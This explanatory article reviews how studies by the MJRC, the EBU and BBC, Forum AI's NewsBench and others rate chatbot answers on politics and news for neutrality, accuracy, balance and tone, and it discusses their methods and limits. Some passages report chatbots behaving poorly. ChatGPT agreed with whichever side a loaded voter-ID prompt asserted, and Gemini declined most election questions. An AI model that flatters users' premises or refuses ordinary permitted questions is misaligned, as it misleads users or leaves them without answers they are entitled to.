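# Rating and comparing free chatbot answers for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone

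## What is being rated, and who does the rating

To compare AI chatbots, testers ask several of them the same questions, score the answers and rank the chatbots by score. Many comparisons cover politics and public life, with questions on subjects such as elections, immigration, minority rights and health services. A correct answer on these subjects can still be poor because it leaves out important information or argues for one side, so testers often score several qualities. For *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) at the Media and Journalism Research Center (MJRC) scored neutrality, factuality, balance and tone.

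### The chatbot and the model beneath it

A chatbot is a product that the public talks to, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. It runs on a model, a system that a company has trained on very large amounts of text to produce replies. The company adds web search, filters that block some requests, and a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message). Software developers can bypass most of these additions by sending text straight to the model through a developer interface, or API.

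Some of the added parts affect the qualities that testers score. Anthropic, which makes Claude, explains in *System prompts* that the prompt in its apps encourages Claude to discuss topics factually and objectively, and that updates to this prompt do not apply to the API. A tester who scores Claude's neutrality through the API therefore does so without an instruction that ordinary users' chats include. The tester cannot simply paste the instruction back in, because Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, which is for some chats with web search turned off.

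In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven systems through both the API and the chat interface between March and May 2026. The systems included GPT-5.4 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The prompts came from nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and for ChatGPT the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Adding publicly circulating copies of the companies' system prompts did not reliably close the gap. Part of it may come from the models themselves, since companies do not reveal exactly which version answers in the chat window and the researchers had to match the versions as best they could. They also switched off web search where they could, although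 search may well be the largest difference between the two channels for questions about current affairs.

None of the nine benchmarks scored balance or tone, so the 3.4 points can't be applied to either. Other behaviour can differ far more between the chat window and the API. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat window as through the API. With ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller and it was the chat version that behaved somewhat worse, so no fixed correction will turn an API score into a chatbot score.

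The free version of a chatbot often runs on a different model from the paid one. In August 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free ChatGPT users and gave Plus and Pro subscribers GPT-5.6 Sol (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). Free users could send unlimited text messages but still had limits on file uploads, images and other tools. Two months earlier, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) had presented Sol as OpenAI's flagship and Luna as the fast, affordable model in the family. Developers paid five times as much for Sol as for Luna, according to prices the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

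On 8 October 2026 OpenAI again announced new models, GPT-6 Sol for paying users and GPT-6 Luna for free ones, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI发布GPT-6* (2026). A September rating of free ChatGPT therefore describes a model that was no longer the default by mid-October.

Few testers have put the free and paid versions of a chatbot through the same test, which would show how much a free user loses. Democracy Reporting International, which campaigns on elections and democracy, did so in the spring of 2024 for *Are Chatbots misinforming us about the European Elections?* (2024), using 100 answers from each version. It judged 70 answers acceptable from the free ChatGPT 3.5 and 78 from ChatGPT 4, which cost 20 dollars a month. The real gap was probably wider, because the testers accepted vague answers that were not inaccurate, and ChatGPT 3.5 was often vague. Both models have long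 been retired. Wang and colleagues used only paid accounts, so their 3.4 points do not describe free versions.

### Four qualities, and one invented answer

An answer is neutral if it does not favour a side on a contested matter. It is factual if its checkable statements (dates, figures, names, causes) are true. It is balanced if it includes the relevant sides, actors and considerations and treats them fairly. Tone is how well the style suits the purpose. For the MJRC, which had professional and research readers in mind, that meant restrained, analytic prose, not polemic. The MJRC's raters scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each of these four criteria.

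Suppose that a state passed a voter ID law in 2023, that a user asks a chatbot about it, and that this is the reply:

> The state's voter ID law, passed in 2021, requires voters to show photo identification at the polling station. Supporters say the rule prevents fraud and raises confidence in elections. Voters without a passport or driving licence can apply for a free identity card.

The tone would suit an encyclopedia, and the wording is neutral because it attributes the case for the law to supporters instead of asserting it. The reply gets the year wrong, so a rater has to decide how much one wrong date should lower the factuality rating when the other statements are true. The reply's main failure is in balance, because it never mentions critics of such laws, who object that some eligible voters, often poorer or older ones, lack the documents and may end up not voting.

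An answer's marks for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone can change independently. Correcting the year raises only the factuality mark. Adding a sentence that says critics "whine" that the law keeps poor people from voting improves balance, because the answer covers more of the dispute, but lowers the marks for tone and neutrality.

The MJRC's rubric, the written rules for its raters, ties neutrality to language and puts one-sided omission under balance. A strict rater could reasonably take points off neutrality as well when an answer gives only the supporters' reasons, on the grounds that it favours a side however calm its wording. Testers who define neutrality differently will give the same answer different scores.

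None of the four criteria measures usefulness. This matters when a chatbot refuses to answer, because a refusal takes no side, contains no false statement and is usually polite. Shortly before the British general election of July 2024, researchers at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford put 100 questions about the election to three chatbots. According to the institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, Google's Gemini answered 10 of them and mostly sent the user to Google Search for the rest. Democracy Reporting International considered such refusals harmless because voters would look elsewhere. But a chatbot that declines nine questions in ten is hardly a good choice for a user, even if it scores well for neutrality.

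### Why people rate the answers

The most obvious reason to rate chatbot answers is that more people now get information from them. The Reuters Institute's yearly news survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets in 2026, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026). In that survey, 10 per cent of respondents said they used AI chatbots for news every week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that only 1 per cent named chatbots as their main source of news. Use doubled in South Korea, Greece and Spain but did not rise in the United States, Britain, France or Germany, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). Among people under 35, 16 per cent used chatbots for news every week.

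Much of what testers ask, however, is background rather than news, such as how Britain funds its health service or how caste works in India. For these questions, the share of people who use AI to get information of any kind is a better guide. In a second survey, summarised in Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026), 38 per cent of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24 per cent in 2025 and 11 per cent in 2024. Three quarters of those who used it for factual questions trusted the answers.

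Many people who use chatbots for news do not check the original source. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked about this, 9 per cent of people used chatbots for news, but only 4 per cent of people, fewer than half of those users, said that they always or often clicked through to the source. The others may often read only the chatbot's answer on a subject, so nothing would correct an omission or slant in it.

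A voter who gets a wrong date or rule from a chatbot can lose their vote. In Democracy Reporting International's test, Gemini gave a wrong date for the 2024 European elections in four languages, and three of the four chatbots explained how to vote by post in Portugal, where voters did not have that option. Governments have also begun to take an interest in neutrality, and the United States has made it a condition for the language models that federal agencies buy.

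### Who the testers are, and what they stand to gain

The organisations that run these comparisons have their own reasons for doing so. Media researchers such as the MJRC want to know how chatbots treat the subjects they already study. They also depend on grants and donations, and ranking famous products is good publicity. The MJRC takes no government money and asks readers for contributions on the same page as its study. Campaigning organisations want a change in policy. Democracy Reporting International used its results to argue that the companies were not meeting their duties under the EU's Digital Services Act and that building chatbots into search engines was "premature and irresponsible", which would have been harder to argue if the chatbots had done well.

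Public broadcasters and newspapers have the most obvious conflict of interest. Their expertise in fact-checking and impartiality makes them good raters, but they compete with the chatbots they rate. The Reuters Institute describes publishers' fear that chatbots will satisfy readers without sending them to the original article, and a report that chatbots garble the news helps publishers in negotiations with AI companies and regulators. Fact-checkers are in a similar position, because there may be less demand for their work if chatbots become reliable at checking facts, while AI companies will need someone to supply corrections if they don't. But testers often depend on fact-checkers' work. In the Reuters Institute's election test, 48 of the 100 questions came from claims that fact-checkers had already examined.

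Academics have less money at stake, but journals and conferences prefer surprising results to dull ones, such as a finding that all the chatbots were about the same. Benchmark companies, which sell model testing, need scores that differ between products for the same reason. If AI companies are their customers, they also need those companies' goodwill. Wang and colleagues point out that benchmark scores affect what buyers choose, what the public trusts and what policymakers do, which gives AI companies a reason to pay for a high ranking.

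AI companies have the best access to their own chatbots and the strongest motive to rate them favourably. When OpenAI released its August 2026 update, it reported that answers with at least one factual error were 62 per cent less common with GPT-5.6 Luna, and 68 per cent less common with GPT-5.6 Sol, than with the older GPT-5.5 Instant. The test used financial, medical and legal prompts that called for factual detail. OpenAI did not give the error rates themselves. If 10 per cent of the older model's answers contained an error, Luna's rate would be just under 4 per cent; if 50 per cent did, it would be 19 per cent. The comparison is also only with OpenAI's own earlier model, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT beats Gemini.

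A tester with an interest in the outcome can still be right, but the interest is a reason to ask for the raw material. Testers differ a good deal in how much of it they release. Democracy Reporting International campaigns, but it published the answers it collected and its reasons for each mark, so a sceptic can mark them again.

### From questionnaires to ratings

In the first tests, from early 2023, researchers used political questionnaires made for people. They had ChatGPT agree or disagree with a list of statements and inferred its political lean from the replies. This was quick, but few users talk to a chatbot that way, and the results didn't show whether ordinary answers were true or complete. Election audits followed at the end of 2023, when the European groups AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch examined what Microsoft's Copilot told users about Swiss and German elections. In the first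 half of 2024, Proof News in the United States, Democracy Reporting International and the German newsroom Correctiv ran their own tests. The Reuters Institute then found ChatGPT-4o correct on 78 per cent of its questions and Perplexity on 83 per cent. The auditors asked questions that a voter might ask, and scored mostly accuracy. Democracy Reporting International also checked for partisanship, but with separate questions, using six to test accuracy and four to test neutrality. In the multi-quality ratings of 2025 and 2026, raters score the same answer on several qualities, as the MJRC's raters did for eight free chatbots in 15 countries. Testers need these combined scores to see when an answer is neutral and calm but leaves out half the dispute.

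### The steps of a comparison

Whoever runs it, a comparison of this kind goes through roughly the same stages.

1. The testers choose the questions: which topics, which countries and languages, and how neutral or loaded the wording should be.
2. They collect the answers. This means deciding on chatbots or models, free or paid versions and web search on or off, and noting the version and the date.
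3. Raters score each answer on each quality, following a rubric. The raters may be experts, journalists, members of the public or an AI judge, which is a language model with instructions to do the scoring.
4. The testers check the raters, usually by having two or more of them score the same answers independently and measuring how far they agree beyond chance.
5. They combine the scores into one number for each chatbot, often a plain average, and so decide (sometimes without noticing) how much a point of tone is worth against a point of factuality.
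6. They work out whether the gaps between chatbots are larger than luck would produce with other questions, other raters or a second run of the same prompts.
7. They publish a ranking, and readers have to judge how far it applies to the chatbot they use now.

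## Three comparisons from start to finish

Three large comparisons from 2025 and 2026 carried out these steps quite differently. The MJRC asked experts to rate short answers from 1 to 5, public broadcasters had their journalists look for faults, and the evaluation company Forum AI used language models to mark each answer as pass or fail.

### The MJRC's expert ratings

Dragomir and colleagues chose 15 countries that differ widely in political system and press freedom, from Canada and Japan to Egypt and Saudi Arabia. They picked two politically sensitive topics for each country, making 30 pairs in all. Britain's topics were the National Health Service and immigration, India's were the caste system and "bulldozer justice" (demolishing buildings as a law-and-order measure), and one of Japan's was the idea of a female emperor. They picked topics to suit the center's interest in media, government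 and human rights, so the scores don't cover most of what people ask a chatbot.

For each pair, a specialist in the country or the topic wrote or checked a one-paragraph description to serve as the baseline. Different experts then rated the chatbots, using the baseline for orientation, so nobody marked a chatbot against their own text. Some of these raters also scored the baselines, but the study reports only the chatbots' scores, so readers can't see what a good human paragraph gets on this scale. A chatbot that averaged 4.6 would be as good as an expert by this measure if the specialists' paragraphs also averaged 4.6, but not if they averaged 4.9.

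In 2025, the raters asked the free versions of eight chatbots short, neutral questions in English and in local languages. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek (from the Chinese company of the same name) and Grok (from Elon Musk's company xAI). The raters recorded version numbers where they could, but the study's web edition doesn't give the versions or the months, so readers can't tell which model produced each chatbot's results.

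The Overall score is the plain average of an answer's marks for the four qualities. An answer with 5 each for neutrality and tone, 4 for factuality and 3 for balance would get 4.25. Raters also wrote short comments, for example that an answer stayed neutral but left out concrete scandals.

Grok came first with an Overall average of 4.59, followed by Gemini (4.35), ChatGPT (4.10), Perplexity (4.03), DeepSeek (3.78) and Meta AI (3.63). The web edition gives no averages for Claude and Copilot, but it describes ChatGPT and Perplexity as next after the two leaders and DeepSeek and Meta AI as trailing. Claude and Copilot therefore presumably came fifth and sixth, with averages between 3.78 and 4.03. The raters found answers from Grok and Gemini fuller and apparently more up to date, with recent election and migration figures, while Meta AI and DeepSeek more often produced short, generic paragraphs.

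The United Kingdom, Spain, Brazil, Canada and Egypt had Overall averages above 4.10, while Indonesia, Argentina and Mexico were at or just below 3.88. Neutrality and tone were good nearly everywhere. Even Argentina and Indonesia, near the bottom, averaged 3.75 for neutrality and 4.00 for tone, compared with 4.69 and 4.56 for the United Kingdom. Balance was weaker, ranging from 4.12 in Brazil to 3.38 in Peru, with France and India at 3.50.

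Dragomir and colleagues link these gaps to the amount of documentation about a country, particularly in English. This may well be right for Indonesia, but French secularism is well documented. A simpler explanation is that some raters may have been stricter than others. They specialised in particular regions or themes, so different countries will mostly have had different raters. Differences in strictness would affect the ranking of chatbots less, as long as each rater marked all eight.

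By topic, answers on social policy and welfare had the highest Overall average, about 4.13, while answers on historical memory and corruption averaged about 3.98. The gap of 0.15 is small, and the social policy answers also had omissions. On Romanian healthcare, the chatbots described low spending, staff shortages and informal payments, but largely left out the hospital fires and infection scandals that Romanians have been arguing about.

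Each country's average for a quality such as balance probably comes from just 16 marks, one for each of the eight chatbots on each of two topics. All the country averages in the web edition (3.75, 3.81, 4.38, 4.69 and so on) are whole sixteenths, rounded to two decimals, as they would be with 16 marks. Although the raters sent hundreds of prompts per topic, changing one of those 16 marks by a point would move the average by 0.06.

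The web edition gives no error margins and no measure of agreement between raters. According to the Media and Journalism Research Center's *Integrity and Verification Note* (2026), the center cross-checked all evaluations for consistency and takes no money from the developers it rated, but the note doesn't give the results of the cross-checks. There is also no mention of blind scoring. The raters put the questions to the chatbots themselves, so they would normally have known whose answer they were marking. An expert who dislikes Musk could have marked Grok down, although Grok's first place gives little reason to think many did.

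The Media and Journalism Research Center's announcement of the results, *New MJRC Study Evaluates Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights*, lists different criteria: factual accuracy, balance, contextual understanding and respect for fundamental rights. The last two are not in the rubric, and respect for rights can conflict with neutrality. An answer on LGBTQ+ rights in Egypt that sides with international human-rights law might do well on respect for rights and badly on neutrality.

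There seem to be two versions of the full report. The first note gives a hash (a digital fingerprint that changes if any character of the file changes) for the final PDF of 12 February 2026. A second note, the Media and Journalism Research Center's *Verification & Integrity Note* (2026), gives a different hash for the final version. Neither note explains the difference.

### The broadcasters' search for faults

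The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC did a narrower study of how chatbots answer questions about the news and what happens to the broadcasters' own reporting in those answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions.

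The organisers took the questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They chose questions that most broadcasters had published something about, and did not try to trick the chatbots. Eighteen broadcasters translated the questions into their own languages.

The test differed from ordinary use in two ways. Each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material, such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few users would add. Broadcasters that normally block AI systems from reading their websites also lifted the blocks while they collected the answers. This probably helped the chatbots, but the opening request may have hurt at least one of them.

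The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. At the time, free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o by default and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Copilot and Perplexity offered no choice of model, and the report doesn't name the models they used. Finland's Yle tested in both Finnish and Swedish, which made 23 sets of 30 questions for four chatbots, or 2,760 possible answers. Refusals, failed attempts and absent journalists reduced this to 2,709. The main results exclude another 353 answers to questions of local interest that some broadcasters added.

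In all, 271 journalists rated the answers. They did so without knowing which chatbot had written them, according to DW, the German international broadcaster, which took part. They judged five things:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited source supports the claim
- whether the answer separates opinion from fact
- editorialisation, which is adding a point of view that isn't in the broadcaster's report
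- context, meaning enough information and perspectives for a non-expert to understand the answer.

Context resembles the MJRC's balance, while opinion and editorialisation cover part of neutrality. There was no separate mark for tone.

For each criterion, journalists could rate an answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues, or choose "don't know". An accuracy issue was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Teams at each broadcaster checked every significant issue for evidence before sending in their results.

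45 per cent of answers had a significant issue on at least one criterion, and 81 per cent had some issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31 per cent of answers, followed by accuracy (20 per cent) and context (14 per cent). Opinion presented as fact affected 6 per cent of answers, and editorialisation affected 6 per cent of those that drew on the broadcaster's material.

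The table gives the percentage of each chatbot's answers with significant issues. The accuracy and context columns come from the counts in the report's appendix, and the accuracy column leaves out the separate question about quotations.

| Chatbot (free version, May–June 2025) | Any criterion | Sourcing | Accuracy, without quotations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | 16 | 10 |
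| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 36 | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 18 | 23 |
| Gemini (2.5 Flash) | 76 | 72 | 14 | 13 |

Gemini was by far the worst overall but the best on factual accuracy. Its 76 per cent comes mostly from problems with sources. Of its answers, 42 per cent had no link to a specific page, and 54 per cent made wrong or uncheckable claims about sources, such as attributing something to the broadcaster without linking to it. The EBU suspects that the opening request caused some of this by prompting Gemini to name the broadcaster. A user who never asks for a particular broadcaster's reporting might see less of the problem, but answers without links would still be hard to check.

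Errors in quotations reduce Gemini's lead on accuracy. Of the answers that contained direct quotations, 20 per cent of Gemini's had significant errors in the quotations, against 4 per cent of Copilot's. With quotations included, all four chatbots have rates of significant error between 18 and 22 per cent.

Gemini also raises the headline figure. The other three chatbots together had significant issues in about 34 per cent of their answers. In its press release, the EBU (2025) called the problem systemic and not tied to language, market or assistant. No chatbot did well, but their rates differed widely, from 30 to 76 per cent. Totals for individual broadcasters ranged from 26 to 67 per cent. The EBU warns against reading these as a ranking of countries, because each set had only about 120 answers and the journalists may have applied the scale differently.

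The BBC's figure comes closest to measuring progress. In a similar test it ran with answers from December 2024, 51 per cent had a significant issue. In the new round, the BBC's own share fell to 37 per cent. The comparison uses 362 answers from the first round and 237 from the second. Accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 per cent, context problems from 22 to 13 per cent, and confusion of opinion with fact from 12 to 3 per cent. Most of the gain in accuracy came from Gemini, where such problems fell from 46 to 25 per cent. ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy.

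It is hard to say how much of this change is due to better chatbots. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, which should have made an improvement harder to find. But the organisers had to finalise the second round's questions further in advance, so fewer of them concerned stories that were still developing, which chatbots are known to handle poorly. ChatGPT used GPT-4o both times, which may partly explain why its accuracy did not change.

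People still cite the study's headline figures, though the models it tested have since been replaced. In July 2026 the EBU called for enforceable rules on the accuracy of AI-generated news at an event alongside a United Nations meeting in Geneva. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cited the 45 and 31 per cent figures in its report on the appeal, when the answers behind them were 13 months old. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the free default by October 2025, before the study came out.

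### NewsBench and its AI judges

Forum AI launched its benchmark NewsBench in May 2026. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which uses 3,135 prompts on politics and current affairs. Of these, 1,500 come from places where people discuss politics, such as Reddit and other forums. Experts wrote 750, some of them to provoke rare but important mistakes, and the remaining 885 are synthetic prompts that fill gaps and even out the collection's political slant. About a third of the prompts concern current events, and Forum AI plans to refresh around 500 every month. NewsBench includes loaded and deliberately awkward questions, so models should fail more often on it than on the EBU's plain questions.

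Language models scored the answers using rules written by experts. Senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders explained how they judge political information, and subject specialists used the resulting guidelines to mark sample answers. The researchers then adjusted the AI judges' instructions until the judges' marks came close to the experts'. The match was closer for neutrality than for factuality. The AI judges could then mark about 12,500 answers, more than four times as many as the EBU's 271 journalists marked.

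Each answer gets a pass or fail for neutrality, under rules that depend on the type of prompt. It passes for factuality only if the judge finds no false claim in it. Its sources get a score from 0 to 100, based on the type of publication and whether a state controls it. If an answer cites no sources, the researchers leave it out of the source average instead of giving it a zero.

Wilde and colleagues did not test the free chatbots. They collected the answers through the companies' APIs, with web search available, high reasoning settings and an instruction to be accurate and concise and to admit uncertainty. These were the results for the model versions of 10 May 2026:

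| Model | Passed neutrality | Passed factuality | Average source quality (0–100) | Lean of non-neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 81.5 | 12.7 times as often left as right |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 78.8 | 4.9 times as often left as right |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% | 74.3 | 15.5 times as often left as right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 73.7 | 4.2 times as often right as left |

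Wilde and colleagues do not combine the columns into one score, so there is no official winner. Gemini is the only model in the top two for neutrality, factuality and source quality, and Grok is last on all three. Claude has the best sources, but fewer than six in ten of its answers pass for factuality, so good citations don't guarantee that the text is right. GPT-5.5 leads on factuality by a wide margin, but it was also one of the two models used to check the claims.

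The column on lean is easy to misread because it covers only answers that failed for neutrality and tilted clearly to the left or right. It leaves out the three quarters of GPT-5.5's answers that passed. Forum AI's launch post, *Introducing NewsBench*, nevertheless has a section headed "every chatbot picks a side". Its best example is a pair of prompts, one asserting that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever claim it was given and Grok took the right-wing position both times, while Claude and Gemini answered both prompts without endorsing either claim.

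The launch post opens with a 90 per cent chance of a materially flawed answer to a question about the American midterm elections, a far more alarming figure than any in the table. An answer counts as flawed if it gets a fact wrong, clearly favours one political side or cites a news outlet that a foreign state controls. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) repeated the figure, as did *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) in Malaysia's The Star the next day. Both articles referred to four chatbots, although Forum AI had queried models through their APIs.

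The 90 per cent figure is difficult to reconstruct. According to Bloomberg, nearly 36 per cent of the election answers contained a factual error, so at least 54 per cent must have had no factual error but a clear lean or a state-controlled source. Across all topics, however, Forum AI found that almost a quarter of answers failed for neutrality and about 15 per cent cited a state-controlled outlet. Even if no answer did both, these add up to less than 40 per cent.

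Election answers may have been much worse than the rest. Or the count may have included other faults in the sources, since Bloomberg quotes the study as saying that answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". More than 45 per cent of all answers cited at least one commercial source, such as a retailer or an investment bank, and counting those as failures would make 90 per cent much easier to reach. The paper's results tables contain neither the 90 per cent figure nor separate figures for elections. Until Forum AI publishes the breakdown, the table is a better guide to these models than the headline.

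### An average, a share and a pass rate

The three studies also report different kinds of numbers, which can make the same answer look good or bad. The invented reply about a voter ID law in the previous section gives the wrong year and never mentions the law's critics. An MJRC rater might still give it 5 for neutrality, 4 for factuality, 2 for balance and 5 for tone, for an average of 4.0, almost the same as Perplexity's.

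A journalist in the EBU study might call the wrong year a minor inaccuracy. But the missing critics could well be a significant context issue, and the lack of any source would certainly be a significant sourcing issue. Either one would put the reply among the 45 per cent. In NewsBench, the wrong year alone would make the reply fail for factuality, and the missing sources would not count against it.

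An average rating lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Most chatbots write calmly, so high marks for tone and neutrality raise the average of an answer that leaves out half the dispute. The average also doesn't show how often answers are bad, which a user would want to know. ChatGPT's 4.10 could come from answers that were all fairly good, or from many excellent ones and a few dreadful ones.

The share of flawed answers shows how often something goes wrong, but it depends on how many faults the testers look for. Adding a criterion can only raise the share. The most common fault in the EBU's study affected 31 per cent of answers, and the other criteria raised the total to 45 per cent. How serious a fault must be to count matters even more, because including minor issues raises the total to 81 per cent. Two studies with different lists of faults can therefore report very different shares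 for equally good chatbots.

NewsBench's pass rate for factuality has no middle grade, so a long answer with one small error counts the same as a wholly false one. This penalises models that write more. Grok's answers contained 19 checkable claims on average and Gemini's 11.5. A similar share of those claims were false, 3.6 per cent for Grok and 3.1 per cent for Gemini, yet 43 per cent of Grok's answers failed, compared with 25 per cent of Gemini's. The two models are about equally reliable for looking up a single date, but someone who forwards whole answers to colleagues will pass on a mistake much more often with Grok.

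## Choosing the questions and collecting the answers

Some questions lead to far more faulty answers than others. In the EBU's test of May and June 2025, 48 per cent of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, not counting sourcing problems. For a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, the figure was 9 per cent. The EBU published the six questions with the worst results and the six with the best. With the same chatbots and journalists, a test using only the worst six would have found significant issues in about 44 per cent of answers, and one using only the best six in about 15 per cent. The four chatbots differed less from each other, with significant accuracy issues in 14 to 20 per cent of answers and significant context issues in 10 to 23 per cent.

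### Topics, and who picks them

Only the AI companies have full records of what people ask their chatbots, so outside testers can't draw a random sample of real questions and have to choose topics some other way.

Dragomir and colleagues picked different topics for each country to suit the MJRC's interests. The United Kingdom ranked first partly because nearly all the chatbots did very well on the National Health Service, whose history and funding are easy to look up. Indonesia's topics were the conflict in West Papua and Joko Widodo's efforts to hold on to power. If the MJRC had asked about hospitals in Indonesia and about Northern Ireland in Britain, the two countries' results might have been much closer.

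The EBU avoided this problem by giving every broadcaster the same 30 questions. But there is plenty of material online about stories that public broadcasters in many countries have covered, and chatbots may do worse on stories that only one country's press follows.

The choice of topics may also affect how chatbots rank. Perplexity scored highest and ChatGPT second lowest in *Can you trust AI*, a test by the British consumer organisation Which? that included questions on savings allowances and broadband. In the MJRC's ratings, ChatGPT was slightly ahead of Perplexity. The two organisations also scored answers differently, so the topics are only one possible explanation.

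### Neutral, loaded and open-ended wording

The MJRC's short, neutral questions are reasonably close to what a curious user with no agenda would ask. They also make balance harder, because a chatbot that describes French secularism in one paragraph has to leave out most of the laws and court rulings that people argue about. The raters gave the answers about France low marks for balance, and those answers often omitted the 2004 law on religious symbols in schools and the 2010 ban on face coverings. Longer answers would probably have earned higher marks for balance, but also given the chatbots more chances to get a fact wrong.

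Many users put an opinion or a mistaken belief into the question. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests how chatbots handle such questions. Its 2025 test used ten false claims, according to Euronews (2025). For each claim, NewsGuard wrote a neutral prompt, a leading prompt that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious prompt that tried to get around the chatbot's safeguards. A single error rate for all three would combine the risk to a sincere reader with the chatbot's usefulness to a propagandist. Most people comparing chatbots for their own use need the error rate for neutral prompts, and perhaps the one for leading prompts if they tend to ask leading questions.

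Open-ended questions can lead to more highly problematic answers than closed ones. BMJ Future Health (2026) reported on a test of five chatbots with 250 health questions. A fifth of the answers, roughly 50, were highly problematic, and 40 of those were responses to open-ended prompts.

People also tend to approve less of answers to charged questions. Testers who want to measure political lean usually write these questions in matching pairs, one from each side.

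### Real questions and invented ones

Real questions keep the vague wording, slang and hidden assumptions that testers would remove. But they were usually first asked somewhere other than a chatbot. The EBU's questions began as searches, and many of NewsBench's come from Reddit and other forums, where people write for other people and may want an argument.

Invented questions are cheap to produce and let testers cover subjects that real users raise too rarely to show up in a sample. Britain's Open Data Institute (ODI) generated over 22,000 pairs of questions and answers from the government's website, gov.uk, and used them to test 11 models. Each question comes with an official answer, which makes marking much easier. But the collection can only include questions that gov.uk answers, and citizens often turn to a chatbot because they couldn't find the answer there.

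NewsBench combines both kinds, and the counts published by Wilde and colleagues show that the mix depends on the subject:

| Origin of the prompts | All prompts | Lasting topics | Current events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world | 48% | 47% | 50% |
| Written by experts | 24% | 32% | 8% |
| Synthetic | 28% | 21% | 42% |

Experts wrote a third of the prompts on lasting topics but very few of those on current events, and some of their prompts were deliberate traps. If a model did worse on lasting topics than on current events, those traps could be the whole reason. The four models' overall pass rates also depend on the mix of expert and Reddit prompts, and nobody knows which mix comes closest to what users ask.

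### A test on the day's news

A chatbot can describe a long-standing topic such as the caste system largely from its training, but it has to search the web for this morning's news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six systems do this.

Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: the English service for the United States and Canada, and the French (for Africa), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions from each service's articles, for a total of 150 a day and 2,100 in all. Each question was in the language of the article and had five possible answers. The questions were about details that a reader of the article would know, such as when and where a Lamborghini had crashed in Kanpur. All six models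 answered at the same time with web search on, so none could use coverage published after the others had answered.

| Model (February 2026) | Correct, multiple choice | Correct, false-premise questions | False premises spotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
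| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

The scores in the first column are a large advance on those from an earlier test built from weekly news quizzes, in which the best systems scored roughly 60 per cent in 2022 and just over 80 per cent in 2024. The order at the top is less certain, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions on which it beat Grok 4 by 0.6 points. The researchers excluded Gemini 3 Flash from the false-premise test for that reason.

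Multiple choice makes the task easier. With web search off, the models answered 51 to 61 per cent of the American and Canadian questions correctly, although the events happened after their training ended. Guessing would have got 20 per cent right. Presumably the models knew enough about the people and places involved to rule out some options.

To see how much the answer options helped, Suzgun and colleagues asked the questions from 6 April 2026 with and without them. Without the options, accuracy fell from 87 per cent to about 70 or 71 per cent, depending on which of three AI judges marked the free-form answers. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 points, Grok 4 lost 13 and GPT-4o mini lost 22, but the models' ranking didn't change. Multiple choice may therefore be good enough for ranking models on facts. The 70 per cent figure is more useful to someone who wants to know how often a chatbot gets a news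 detail right, though even that comes from unusually precise questions. Multiple-choice answers also contain no prose, so they can't be used to score balance or tone.

Each false-premise question altered one fact about a real event. For example, the BBC had described the nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and one question asked who was in the group of six survivors. The models could choose "Insufficient information to answer" as a sixth option. Four models that had scored between 88 and 96 per cent on ordinary questions scored between 19 and 70 per cent on these, and GPT-5 did barely better than chance.

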